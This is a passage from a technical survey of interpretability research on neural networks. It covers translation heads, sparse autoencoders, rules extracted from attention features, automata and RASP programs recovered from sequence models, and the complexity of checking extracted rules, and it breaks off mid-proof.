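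Zhang and colleagues also trained the model further on translation, changing only the important heads. Its BLEU score from Chinese to English rose from 15.6 to 21.3, compared with 20.4 after training all its weights and 16.9 after training an equal number of randomly chosen ones. Training these heads is clearly an effective way to improve translation, but the scores don't show what the heads compute.

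Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, moved on to whole sentences, using Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama models and 20 translation directions, all into or out of English. They spoiled the five example translations in each prompt, either by putting the translations into a mixture of languages or by replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. Then they restored one head at a time to its average activation from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct next token recovered. Heads whose restoration helped when the languages were mixed are "language heads", and those whose restoration helped when the sentences were unrelated are "translation heads". In Gemma-3-12B, only five to ten heads stood out. The top 5% of each kind overlapped little, with shared heads making up 13% of the two lists combined.

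Removing 1% of the heads in Gemma-3-12B damaged translation far more than removing random heads. Which heads mattered most depended on the direction:

- From English into other languages, removing language heads made the model switch between languages within a sentence. Removing translation heads caused a more gradual decline, often with the source repeated.
- Into English, removing translation heads did the most damage, and the model kept writing English whichever heads were missing.

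The team also gave the model a sentence without asking for a translation, and steered it by adding the heads' average outputs from intact prompts to its activations. Steering about 1% of the heads of each kind produced translations about as good as those from an explicit instruction, but steering only one kind didn't work well.

This is strong evidence that the heads affect whether the model translates and into which language, but it isn't evidence about links between words, because the steering signal is an average over many sentences and can't specify that "house" corresponds to "maison" in this one. The signals from translation heads also worked when the team took them from another language pair, except when a language the model knows poorly, such as Wolof, was involved. They seem to carry a general instruction to preserve the meaning.

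Lasnier and colleagues report that Liu and co-workers found separate heads in 2026 that match each generated token to its source token, and showed that these heads matter by switching them off. None of these alignment heads were among the heads that Lasnier and colleagues had found in a small Qwen model. The contrast used in their search probably explains much of this, because neither of their two kinds of spoiled example tests which source word the model is currently translating. Similarly, the contrasting prompts of Zhang and colleagues remove the name of the target language, and four of their five most important heads were language heads. Their most important head had almost no effect in the sentence experiments.

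### Testing a single link

Suppose an aligner links "house" to "maison" in the translation of "la maison blanche" as "the white house". A bilingual reader can confirm, without running the network, that the words correspond. Their correspondence doesn't show that the network needed "maison" to produce "house", because "the white" already makes "house" likely.

One can test this by replacing "maison" with "voiture" (car), keeping "the white" fixed, and measuring the probabilities of the next word. If "car" replaces "house" as the most probable word, the network relied on that position of the source. If "house" remains the most probable, the link is correct as a translation but a poor explanation of this output. Replacing "blanche" with another adjective is a useful control. It should have much less effect at this step, and if it has just as much, the network may be sensitive to any change.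 Word removal works in a similar way, which may be why it had the lowest perplexity in the proxy experiments of Li and colleagues.

The replacement test shows that "maison" mattered, but not which parts of the network carried the information. To find out, one would have to alter the attention heads that supplied the link, at the step where the network chooses "house". If those heads carried the information, giving them the activations they have when the source contains "voiture", with the rest of the network unchanged, should raise the probability of "car" more than doing the same to other heads. If it doesn't, the network may not have relied on those heads to translate "maison" as "house", even if their attention weights match the human links perfectly.

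## What rules can be read from the attention heads of a language model?

If switching off a translation head damages the translation, the model depends on that head, but the experiment doesn't show which words the head responds to or what it contributes. Writing a rule for the head requires readable names for its inputs and outputs. Towell and Shavlik's networks had such names because they started from existing rules. Nobody names the parts of a language model before training, so a part is readable only if it happens to have a single meaning.

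### Unmixing the numbers

One hidden unit, or neuron, in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it as an example of why neurons are hard to study, because many respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. A rule about this neuron would have the condition "a cat's face or the front of a car", and a rule that combined several such neurons would be very hard to read.

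The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts with the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is positive for A and negative for B and C, so it has no single meaning. To recover the concepts, one multiplies the activations by each pattern, number by number, adds up the products and sets negative sums to 0. When only A is present, the results are 1, 0 and 0. When A and B are present, they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right concepts at half strength. When all three are present, the patterns cancel out, so superposition works only if few concepts occur together.

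A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for such patterns when nobody knows them in advance. It approximates a list of activations x as

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ.

Each d is a pattern, called a feature, and each f is a ReLU unit that measures how active the feature is. Training makes the approximation close while keeping most f values at zero. People usually name the features by reading the texts that activate them most strongly.

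### Are neurons readable after all?

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are easier to read than this history suggests. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape. Cammarata had co-written the 2020 work that made the neuron famous. The new description also fits the Hindustan Times' report, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that the neuron responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

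Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two results aren't directly comparable. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL is about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons.

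These percentages depend on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a single meaning that was gradually extended. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this definition of a single meaning is too loose. For rule extraction, whether a short list of conditions predicts when the neuron is active matters more than whether we call this one meaning or three.

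Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested such predictions on the larger model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A second model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. However, the passages that didn't activate it were random text, which seldom resembles those that do. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero increased Qwen's loss by only 2.9%, which matters because the descriptions predict strong activations best. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

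Another approach is to look at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, Anthropic) describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A rule for this neuron would have an odd condition but a simple conclusion. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

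All these results concern the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers. Each neuron has its own activation function, which gives it a separate role. An attention head outputs a list of numbers with no such function. If one rotated this list, so that every number became a mixture of the old ones, and undid the rotation in the weights that process it next, the network would compute exactly the same thing. There is therefore little reason to expect any one of these numbers to have a meaning, even if Cammarata is right about neurons, so a rule for a head needs features from somewhere else.

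### Turning a head into pairs of features

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used one sparse autoencoder for a head's inputs and another for its output, then calculated how the input features determine each output feature. They worked with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

At every position in a text, a head multiplies the incoming list of numbers x by three fixed tables of weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The results are a query, a key and the value that the head's attention weights multiply. The attention from the current position t to position i, which can be t itself or any earlier position, depends on how well the query at t matches the key at i:

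attention(t, i) is proportional to exp(W_Q xₜ · W_K xᵢ).

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products.

Friedman and colleagues then replace each x with its features. This leads to two scores, where u is the pattern that the output autoencoder uses to detect the output feature:

attn-score(q, k) = W_Q d_q · W_K d_k

value-score(k) = W_V d_k · u

The attn-score measures how strongly feature q at the current position directs attention to positions with feature k. The value-score measures how much feature k activates the output feature once it receives attention. Both scores depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every text. Together with the activations of the input features, they determine the output feature, apart from the autoencoder's approximation error.

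In one first-layer head, an output feature is active at the last word of "If you want to take the risk, then". An input feature for "If" has the highest value-score, 0.139. The query feature that directs the most attention to it represents "then" and has an attn-score of 0.132. The rule is therefore "if the current word is 'then' and 'If' came earlier, the output feature is active". This pair of features explains most of the texts that activate the output feature.

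The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues first select the 100 features with the highest value-scores, then the 100 best query features for each of those, which leaves 10,000 pairs. They rank these in two ways:

- The weight-based ranking multiplies the two scores. The pair "If" and "then" gets 0.139 × 0.132 = 0.018.
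- The gradient-based ranking attaches a multiplier of 1 to every pair's attn-score and measures how much a small change in the multiplier would alter the output feature's activation, averaged over sample texts.

The weight-based ranking can put pairs at the top that never occur in the sample, while the gradient-based ranking gives such pairs no credit. For a feature related to cars, the top weight-based pair is "vehicle" followed by "sober". The texts that activate this feature most include ones about a vehicle veering off a highway, a new sports sedan and Tesla's Autopilot, but the published excerpts don't contain "sober".

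### Skip-grams, absences and counts

A skip-gram rule allows any number of words between its two parts, as when "if" is followed later by "then". Friedman and colleagues give the example "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English", in which the head promotes "English" if the text mentions a Canadian city and the current word is "speaks". An output feature may have many such rules, any one of which is enough to activate it.

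An absence rule describes an exception, such as "[Montreal] ... speaks ↛ English", where the crossed arrow means the pattern suppresses the output. A real example from GPT-2 small is a feature that is active at the end of web addresses. Its main rule is "://" followed by "com", but the feature stays inactive if the text also contains "twitter".

The scores help to explain this. "://" has a value-score of 0.119, while "twitter" is almost neutral at −0.007. However, the query feature for "com" has a higher attn-score with "twitter" (0.097) than with "://" (0.079), and any attention that "twitter" receives is lost to the other words. Suppose "://" has 88% of the attention in an ordinary address, and the rest goes to neutral words. Its contribution to the output feature is 0.88 × 0.119 = 0.105. If "twitter" gets 71% and "://" is left with 25%, the total falls to 0.25 × 0.119 − 0.71 × 0.007 =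 0.025, and nearly all of the drop comes from the attention that "://" lost.

People who study a feature by reading the texts that activate it would probably miss this rule. They would describe the feature as "the end of a web address", which fits every example they see. The addresses that contradict this description don't activate the feature, so they aren't among those texts. To find them among the inactive texts, a reader would already have to suspect that "twitter" matters. The exception is directly visible in the weights as a key feature with a high attn-score and a low value-score.

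Counting rules arise when a head spreads its attention over many positions. Suppose the start of the text always gets four times as much attention as one occurrence of "games", and all other words get none. The share of attention on "games" is then 1/5 with one occurrence, 2/6 with two and 3/7 with three. An output feature that becomes active when this share exceeds 0.3 implements the rule "'games' occurs at least twice". Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small that tends to be more active when "games" is repeated. A head can also compare two counts if one word has a positive value-score and another a negative one. Yao and colleagues had earlier shown how a head could use this to check whether every opening parenthesis has a closing one.

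### How common are absence rules?

Friedman and colleagues estimated this by taking the strongest pair for each output feature and looking for a distractor, which is another key feature with a higher attn-score and a negative value-score. They report in the abstract that over a fourth of features have absence rules, in the introduction that over a third have a distractor, and in the results section that a majority do. The first two figures accompany remarks about the first layer, and a chart in the appendix shows that distractors become more common in higher layers. All three statements can therefore be true if the share is above a third in the first layer and above half overall.

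The estimate is also rough because the search covers 24,576 candidates and may find a distractor that never occurs in the same text as the main pair. It misses words with a value-score of zero or slightly above, which could suppress the feature just by taking attention away from the main pair.

Two further checks suggest that many of the distractors do matter. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained a feature's main pair also contained its distractor, and the feature was less active in those texts on average. For features in the first layer, the team also put one to four copies of the distractor in front of texts that activated the feature, and the activation fell further with each copy. Part of this effect may not be specific to the distractor, because any added word takes some attention and the team doesn't describe a comparison with neutral words.

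### Do the rules predict when a feature is active?

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each of the 144 heads and tested 100 randomly chosen features per head. They tested each feature on about 50 text openings that strongly activated it and 50 that didn't activate it at all. The skip-gram rules predicted that a feature was active if any of the listed pairs was present.

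The paper presents precision (the share of these predictions that were correct), recall (the share of active cases that the rules found) and F1 only as curves. The gradient-based ranking found more of the active cases with fewer pairs than the weight-based ranking, but its precision was lower. F1 was worse in higher layers, even with more pairs. The paper concludes that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well.

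Half of the examples in each test set were active, so a rule that always predicts "active" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Only the part of a score above this baseline is evidence for the rules. Adding pairs to such a list can never lower its recall, because any one match is enough. If all 2,048 features of each of the 144 heads needed 100 rules, the complete list would have more than 29 million rules.

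The inactive texts were also chosen at random, which makes the test easy in the same way as the neuron test by Tigges and colleagues. A random text rarely contains a web address, let alone one with "twitter", so a rule that ignores the exception scores almost as well as one that includes it. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their test favours recall over precision. A harder test would use texts that contain the pair but don't activate the feature.

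Even a perfect score would only mean that the rules predict a feature inside the network, and not the next word. Several steps are still missing in between:

- The output features have no formal description. The name "English" in the illustration has to come from a person who reads examples, with the risk of error that the rules were meant to avoid.
- In the first layer, input features correspond to words. In later layers, they depend on earlier heads and feed-forward layers, so a complete rule becomes a chain such as "[a] ... [b] ... [c] → d". The method leaves out the feed-forward layers, which makes these chains incomplete.
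- The search assumes that the same feature attracts attention and activates the output. A head that always attends to the previous word, and responds if it is an adjective, breaks this assumption, because position determines the attention and meaning determines the output.
- Each rule considers one pair at a time. If "If" is far from "then", a feature for position may cancel the match between the two words.

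For some much smaller transformers, researchers have obtained complete programs instead of partial lists like these.

### Attempts on other models

*Semantic regexes*, a notation for describing the features of large language models, could help with the unnamed outputs. The notation combines building blocks for patterns of words and meanings with modifiers for context and quantity, and its descriptions are as accurate as ones in ordinary language (*Semantic Regexes*, 2026). A program could check these descriptions more consistently than a loose phrase like "things to do with cars". But a description based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly could still miss the exception for "twitter".

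Better input features might also help. Friedman and colleagues suggested training autoencoders directly on queries and keys, and *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a failed attempt to do this for a head that helps a model choose a plural verb after a plural subject. Removing a single feature from the query weakened the link between the "plural noun" and "plural verb" features by more than half for 11.04% of the autoencoder's 1,024 features, compared with 11.62% of random directions. The trained features were no better than random ones for explaining why this head attended to the subject. This is only one head, so other autoencoders might do better.

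In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of directions in which queries and keys have to match to produce a high attention score, rather than listing features for each separately. In large language models, they found such groups for categories of meaning and for binding, which keeps track of which items in a text belong together. They could also divide an attention score among the groups. This gives the part of a rule that determines where a head attends, but what the head then adds to the output still has to be read from the values.

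## Can a sequence network be rewritten as an automaton or a program?

A rule for a single attention feature covers a tiny part of a transformer, but for some small networks that process sequences, researchers have recovered a description of the whole computation. They began with recurrent networks, which carry a state from one symbol to the next, as automata do. An automaton has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. It accepts a string if reading the string leaves it in a state marked as accepting. A recurrent network's state, by contrast, can take too many values to list.

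### Grouping hidden states

Early methods assume that the hidden states of a well-trained network form separate clusters, each corresponding to one state of an automaton. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure, which is to run the network on many strings, cluster its hidden states, record which cluster follows which after each symbol, and then merge equivalent clusters.

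Suppose an invented network with two hidden units accepts strings with an even number of 1s. The first unit is close to 1 after an odd number of 1s and close to 0 otherwise. The second is close to 1 if the last symbol was a 1. Rounding both units gives four clusters:

| Cluster | Next cluster after a 0 | Next cluster after a 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (start) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Yes |
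| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | No |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | No |

The first two rows have the same entries, so they merge into one state, A. The last two merge into B. The result is the automaton from the first section, which switches states at every 1 and accepts in A. On the string 1011 it moves to B, stays in B, returns to A and ends in B, so it rejects the string, which has three 1s.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) sets out the general principle behind this merging. Two beginnings of a string belong to the same state if every possible continuation leads to the same verdict for both. A finite automaton exists only if this rule gives a finite number of states.

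Rounding is practical only for very small networks, since 50 hidden units already give 2⁵⁰ possible clusters. Wang and colleagues used k-means, for which the user chooses the number of clusters in advance. Too few clusters cause conflicting transitions. If k-means merged the clusters "0, 1" and "1, 1" in the example, a 0 would lead from the merged cluster sometimes to "0, 0" and sometimes to "1, 0", so the network would look random although it isn't. Wang and colleagues kept only the more frequent transition.

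John Kolen argued in 1994 that these conflicts might be unavoidable, because two nearly identical hidden states can drift apart later. Wang and colleagues tested this on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages such as "strings without three 0s in a row", and found that the network's initial hidden state barely affected the extraction. Most of the automata were as accurate as their networks, and some were more accurate on long strings, probably because small errors in a network's numbers can build up over a long string, whereas an automaton is always in exactly one of its states. These more accurate automata are better replacements for their networks, but have lower fidelity to them on long strings.

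### Queries and counterexamples

With k-means, the user fixes the number of clusters before extraction begins, and the method can't detect when that number is too small. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) avoids this by using L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query is a single string, which the network accepts or rejects. An equivalence query is a complete automaton, and the reply must be either "correct" or a string on which the automaton is wrong.

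L* needs five membership queries to build the two-state automaton for the parity network. The network accepts the empty string and "0" but rejects "1", so "1" must lead to a second state. It rejects "10" and accepts "11", so from the second state a 0 changes nothing and a 1 leads back to the first.

If the network instead accepted strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of four, the same queries would produce an automaton that accepts only strings with no 1s. The string 1111 is a counterexample. L* then tests its existing strings with endings of the counterexample, such as 111. The network accepts 1 followed by 111 but rejects 11 followed by 111, so "1" and "11" need separate states.

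Finding counterexamples is the hard part, because nobody can test every string. Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a second one, which they build from a rough division of the network's hidden states. When the two classify a string differently, the method checks the network's output to find which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample, so every counterexample is genuine. If the second automaton is wrong, the method splits one of its regions of hidden states in two. When the two automata agree, both could still differ from the network.

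The method recovered all seven Tomita grammars, each in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues also trained 54 networks on random automata and recovered the exact language from 36 of them. On such networks, rounding didn't finish within 1,000 seconds and often produced more than 60,000 states.

They then tried balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can recognise at every depth, because it would need another state for each open parenthesis. L* learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample. From one network, the method extracted an automaton that was correct up to depth eight and had 99.98% fidelity on the training strings. When the counterexamples came from random strings instead, the automaton reached depth two and 87.12% fidelity.

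The search also exposed mistakes. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method never found a good automaton for this network. The last one it produced had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what the network learned, though L* also works poorly on irregular behaviour.

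### Short programs and longer inputs

Transformers call for a different kind of description from finite automata. An automaton needs only two states to compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even, but transformers trained on parity usually fail on strings longer than those they trained on. A transformer has no state that it updates symbol by symbol. Its attention heads take weighted averages over positions, which makes the share of 1s easy to compute but parity hard. In a string of 100 symbols, changing a 0 to a 1 reverses the parity but moves the share by only one hundredth. Averages also make it easy to check whether a string has more 1s than 0s, which is impossible for a finite automaton because it would need a separate state for every possible difference between the two counts.

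In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in a version of RASP solves the task. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), such programs exist for counting, sorting, finding the most common item and copying a list with no repeated items. None is known for parity, addition or copying a list with repeated items, and transformers generalise badly on all three.

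A more exact version of the conjecture uses C-RASP, a language whose programs count how often something has occurred so far and compare sums of these counts. For example, "more 1s than 0s" is written #[1] − #[0] > 0. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, a solution in C-RASP guarantees generalisation to longer inputs. The proof assumes an idealised learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the proof concerns a series of transformers trained on longer and longer inputs, not a single network after ordinary training.

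*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an apparent counterexample to the hypothesis. C-RASP can't express parity in general, but it can if a string has at most 50 ones, because the program can list the even counts from 0 to 50. The hypothesis therefore predicts that transformers will generalise on this restricted task, but they don't.

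Zetzsche and colleagues explain this by the length of the program. They proved, for two restricted versions of C-RASP, that the number of training strings needed grows at most exponentially with program size. The parity program gets longer with every case it lists. A program for "more than 50 1s" needs only one comparison, and raising the limit to 5,000 adds two digits. In their experiments, transformers generalised much better on this counting task than on restricted parity. But the result is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that parity needs so many examples.

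### Turning a transformer into code

None of this shows that trained transformers contain such programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried to extract them from small models that resemble GPT-2. A program in their target language, D-RASP, starts with two variables at each position, the token and the position number. Each is a list of 0s with a single 1. For example, in an alphabet of a, b and c, the token "b" is (0, 1, 0). The program computes everything else from these variables with four operations.

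| Operation | What it computes | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| select | A score for each pair of positions, looked up in a table of weights | Matching of queries and keys |
| aggregate | An average over the current and earlier positions, weighted by these scores | Output of an attention head |
| element-wise operation | A function of the variables at one position | Feed-forward layer |
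| project | Scores for the possible next tokens | Final layer |

The translation works because a transformer mostly adds vectors. A head in the first layer receives the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. The attention score for two positions multiplies two such sums, so it splits into four products: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each product becomes a select operation with its own table. The token-with-token table has a row and a column for every token, so a reader can look up how strongly "a" directs attention to "b" without needing an autoencoder to name the rows.

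Layer normalisation is the one obstacle. At several points, the transformer subtracts the average of the numbers at a position from each of them, then divides by their standard deviation. The divisor depends on all the numbers, so the result no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues replace the division with multiplication by constants. They prove that if this leaves the network's outputs unchanged, the D-RASP program gives exactly the same outputs as the network.

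The exact program can be extremely long. Each head produces an averaged version of every variable, and the feed-forward layer then transforms each one. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold at each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. A one-layer model becomes 56 lines of code, and a four-layer model becomes 16,201,616 lines. About 16 million of these are select operations in the last layer, where each of the four heads compares 2,000 variables with 2,000 others.

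Most of the program's lines turn out to be unnecessary. Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to every connection, and a closed gate replaces what passes through it with a constant. They train the gates to close wherever possible while changing the outputs only slightly. They first prune connections between whole heads and layers, then the paths through them, and finally the individual products in the attention scores, so that they never have to write out the full program.

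The method then replaces each remaining table or function, where possible, with a standard one from a library, such as "the key equals the query". This works for about a third of the select operations and a fifth of the element-wise ones. A person has to interpret the rest from charts of their values.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the model on at least 90% of inputs. This measure of fidelity is strict, because a single different token in a long output makes the whole input count as a mismatch.

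### Three lines for the most frequent character

One of the tasks is to find the most frequent letter in a string. The 56 lines and the 16,201,616 lines both shrank to the same three steps:

1. Average the token variable over all positions so far, with equal weights.
2. Use each letter's share as its score, and ignore the special markers.
3. Convert the scores into probabilities.

For the string "baca", the model reads a start marker, the four letters and a separator. At the separator, the average is 2/6 for "a", 1/6 for "b", 1/6 for "c" and 1/6 for each marker, and "a" gets the highest score. The program doesn't depend on the length of the string, which explains how a model trained on strings of fewer than 50 symbols could be right on 98% or more of strings with 101 to 150. Ten models with different random starting weights all yielded this program, although pruning left different connections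 in some of them.

Copying a list with no repeated tokens takes two rounds of attention. The first stores the preceding token at every position. The second finds the position whose stored token matches the current one and outputs the token there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 14, it finds the position where 14 is stored as the preceding token and writes the token there, 23.

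The program for brackets nested at most four deep has to count open brackets, but a head can only compute each symbol's share of the tokens so far. The program therefore uses the start marker, which occurs exactly once, as a unit. After the marker, two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the shares are 1/4, 2/4 and 1/4. The opening brackets' share exceeds the closing brackets' share by 1/4, which equals the marker's share, so one bracket is open. The program allows another opening bracket while this difference is less than four times the marker's share, and allows the string to end when the difference is zero.

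### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained models with one to four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. They trained the models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested generalisation on inputs of 51 to 150 symbols. The table shows results for the model that generalised best on each task.

| | Generalised | Decompiled among these | Did not generalise | Decompiled among these |
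|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

As the conjecture predicts, the models did not generalise on three of the algorithmic tasks: parity, addition and copying with repetitions. The parity model was right on 93.9% of short strings but only 63.2% of the longest.

The 90% criterion applies before the last simplification, which replaces the original tables and functions with standard ones. After that step, the program for one model that solves three interleaved majority problems matched the model on only 80% of inputs, and one of the counting programs matched its model on 86%. Average fidelity stayed at 95%.

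### What a failed decompilation shows

Huang and colleagues interpret the failures to mean that the models that don't generalise probably contain no short program. Alternatively, those models may contain one that the method failed to find.

The bracket languages show that the method can fail for other reasons. It worked for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not for 3, although the depth-3 model was right on every test string. Changing a four to a three in the depth-4 program would solve the task, so a short program exists. The model may have used a different algorithm that relies on the division in layer normalisation, which D-RASP can't express. The same obstacle stopped the decompilation of four other models that generalised perfectly, including one for the simple language of strings without three 0s in a row. Theory did predict the failure for one of the other three, because C-RASP can't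 express its language.

The test itself makes failure likely for models that don't generalise. The program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 symbols, most of them longer than any in training. A model's errors on these longer inputs may follow no simple pattern, so a short program that describes its behaviour on short inputs could still fail. Huang and colleagues checked this by requiring a match only up to 50 symbols for six models that were almost perfect on short inputs and poor on the longest ones. Three of the six could then be decompiled, so they had failed the original test only because of their behaviour on longer inputs. The other three still couldn't be decompiled, which fits Huang and colleagues' interpretation better.

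Another check does too. They restored the original layer normalisation and pruned the failed models again, and most still needed many of their connections to give the same answers. But a computation that takes many lines in D-RASP could be short in another language, as parity is when written as an automaton.

Generalising and being decompilable are also less closely linked than the table suggests. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten more models from different random starting weights. For interleaved majority, they decompiled two models, though none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. For copying in reverse, they decompiled nine models, but only eight generalised. For copying lists in which no pair of neighbours repeats, all ten generalised, but only seven could be decompiled.

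A successful decompilation is therefore good evidence that a short program can reproduce the model's behaviour, although different programs may do so equally well. A failure is much weaker evidence that no such program exists. To measure how often the method misses one, someone could apply it to transformers that implement a known program. The tool Tracr can build these by compiling RASP code into weights, but Huang and colleagues worked only with models trained in the ordinary way.

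Another way to reduce the risk of failure is to design the transformer for extraction. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained one in which every variable is a single number, every head ends up copying a value from one position, and each feed-forward unit usually combines two values. They tested whether a head always reads from a fixed distance back or selects the largest or smallest recent value, then searched for a formula that fits each unit. For one task they recovered code that checks whether the last two bits differ. Their method performed about as well as MIPS, an earlier method that extracts programs from recurrent networks. Like the Łukasiewicz networks, it can't be used to explain a transformer already trained in the usual way.

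### From small models to language models

Each model that Huang and colleagues decompiled had learned a single task with at most about 150 different symbols. A language model learns grammar, facts and many kinds of problem at once, and they doubt that any short program could describe all of this.

Size is another difficulty. Counted the same way, GPT-2 small would become a program of about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but it works only if most connections are unnecessary. A token-with-token table for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries. In larger programs, some variables may also remain lists of unnamed numbers. This happens when the output of a feed-forward layer passes through a head into another feed-forward layer.

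The method also assumes a separate embedding for every position, as in GPT-2, while most newer models represent position differently. Layer normalisation may be less of a problem, because Baroni and co-workers showed in 2025 that further training can make GPT-2 models work without its division step, with little loss in performance. However, a program extracted afterwards would describe the retrained model rather than the original.

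Parts of a language model may still be readable as programs. In real language models, researchers have found pairs of heads, known as induction heads, that carry out the same two steps as the copying program. Huang and colleagues suggest looking for more such subprograms, each handling one kind of task, but have not yet tried their method on a language model.

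## How can we check that an extracted rule holds?

Huang and colleagues counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched its transformer on at least 90% of test inputs. Even a perfect match on test inputs wouldn't prove that a rule holds for every input. Wurm studied how hard such proofs are, and separated three questions:

- Does a rule hold for every input to the network?
- Is a set of rules consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of them?
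- Is the set exhaustive, meaning that it leaves at most one possible output for every input?

For a network whose input and output are each a single number, the rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x ≥ 0, the output is 0" are consistent and exhaustive, because only the function that is always 0 obeys both. The first rule alone is consistent but not exhaustive, since ReLU(x) obeys it too. The rules "if x ≤ 0, the output is 0" and "if x is between −1 and 1, the output is 1" contradict each other at x = 0, and they leave the output at x = 2 open. We can find this contradiction without running the network, and it proves that at least one of the rules is false.

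The rules in a decision tree cover every input and never assign it conflicting classes, because each input ends at exactly one leaf. Rules extracted one at a time can conflict or leave inputs uncovered. An Anchor, for example, is a local rule that lists a few features of one input. As long as those features stay the same, the model nearly always gives the same answer. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports a search for conflicts among the Anchors for many inputs, which found some in every combination of three datasets and several kinds of model.

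Wurm proved that when a ReLU network outputs a number rather than a class, a finite set of interval, half-space or M-of-N rules can be both consistent and exhaustive only if the network gives the same output for every input. A rule like "if x is between 0 and 1, the output is between 3 and 4" doesn't determine which output belongs to which input, so rearranging the outputs within a small region breaks no rule. A rule like "if x is positive, the output is 2x" avoids this limit because its conclusion depends on the input.

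### Why checking one rule can be hard

Wurm proved that checking whether a rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class co-NP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is a counterexample to the rule. The co-NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in the class. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No method can therefore check rules fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

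The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three statements with "or". An example with two clauses is

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c).

The network has one input for each letter. Let f be the function that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns lower ones into 0 and turns higher ones into 1, which a few ReLU units can compute. The network then calculates

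value of "a" = f(2a − 1), value of "not a" = f(1 − 2a)

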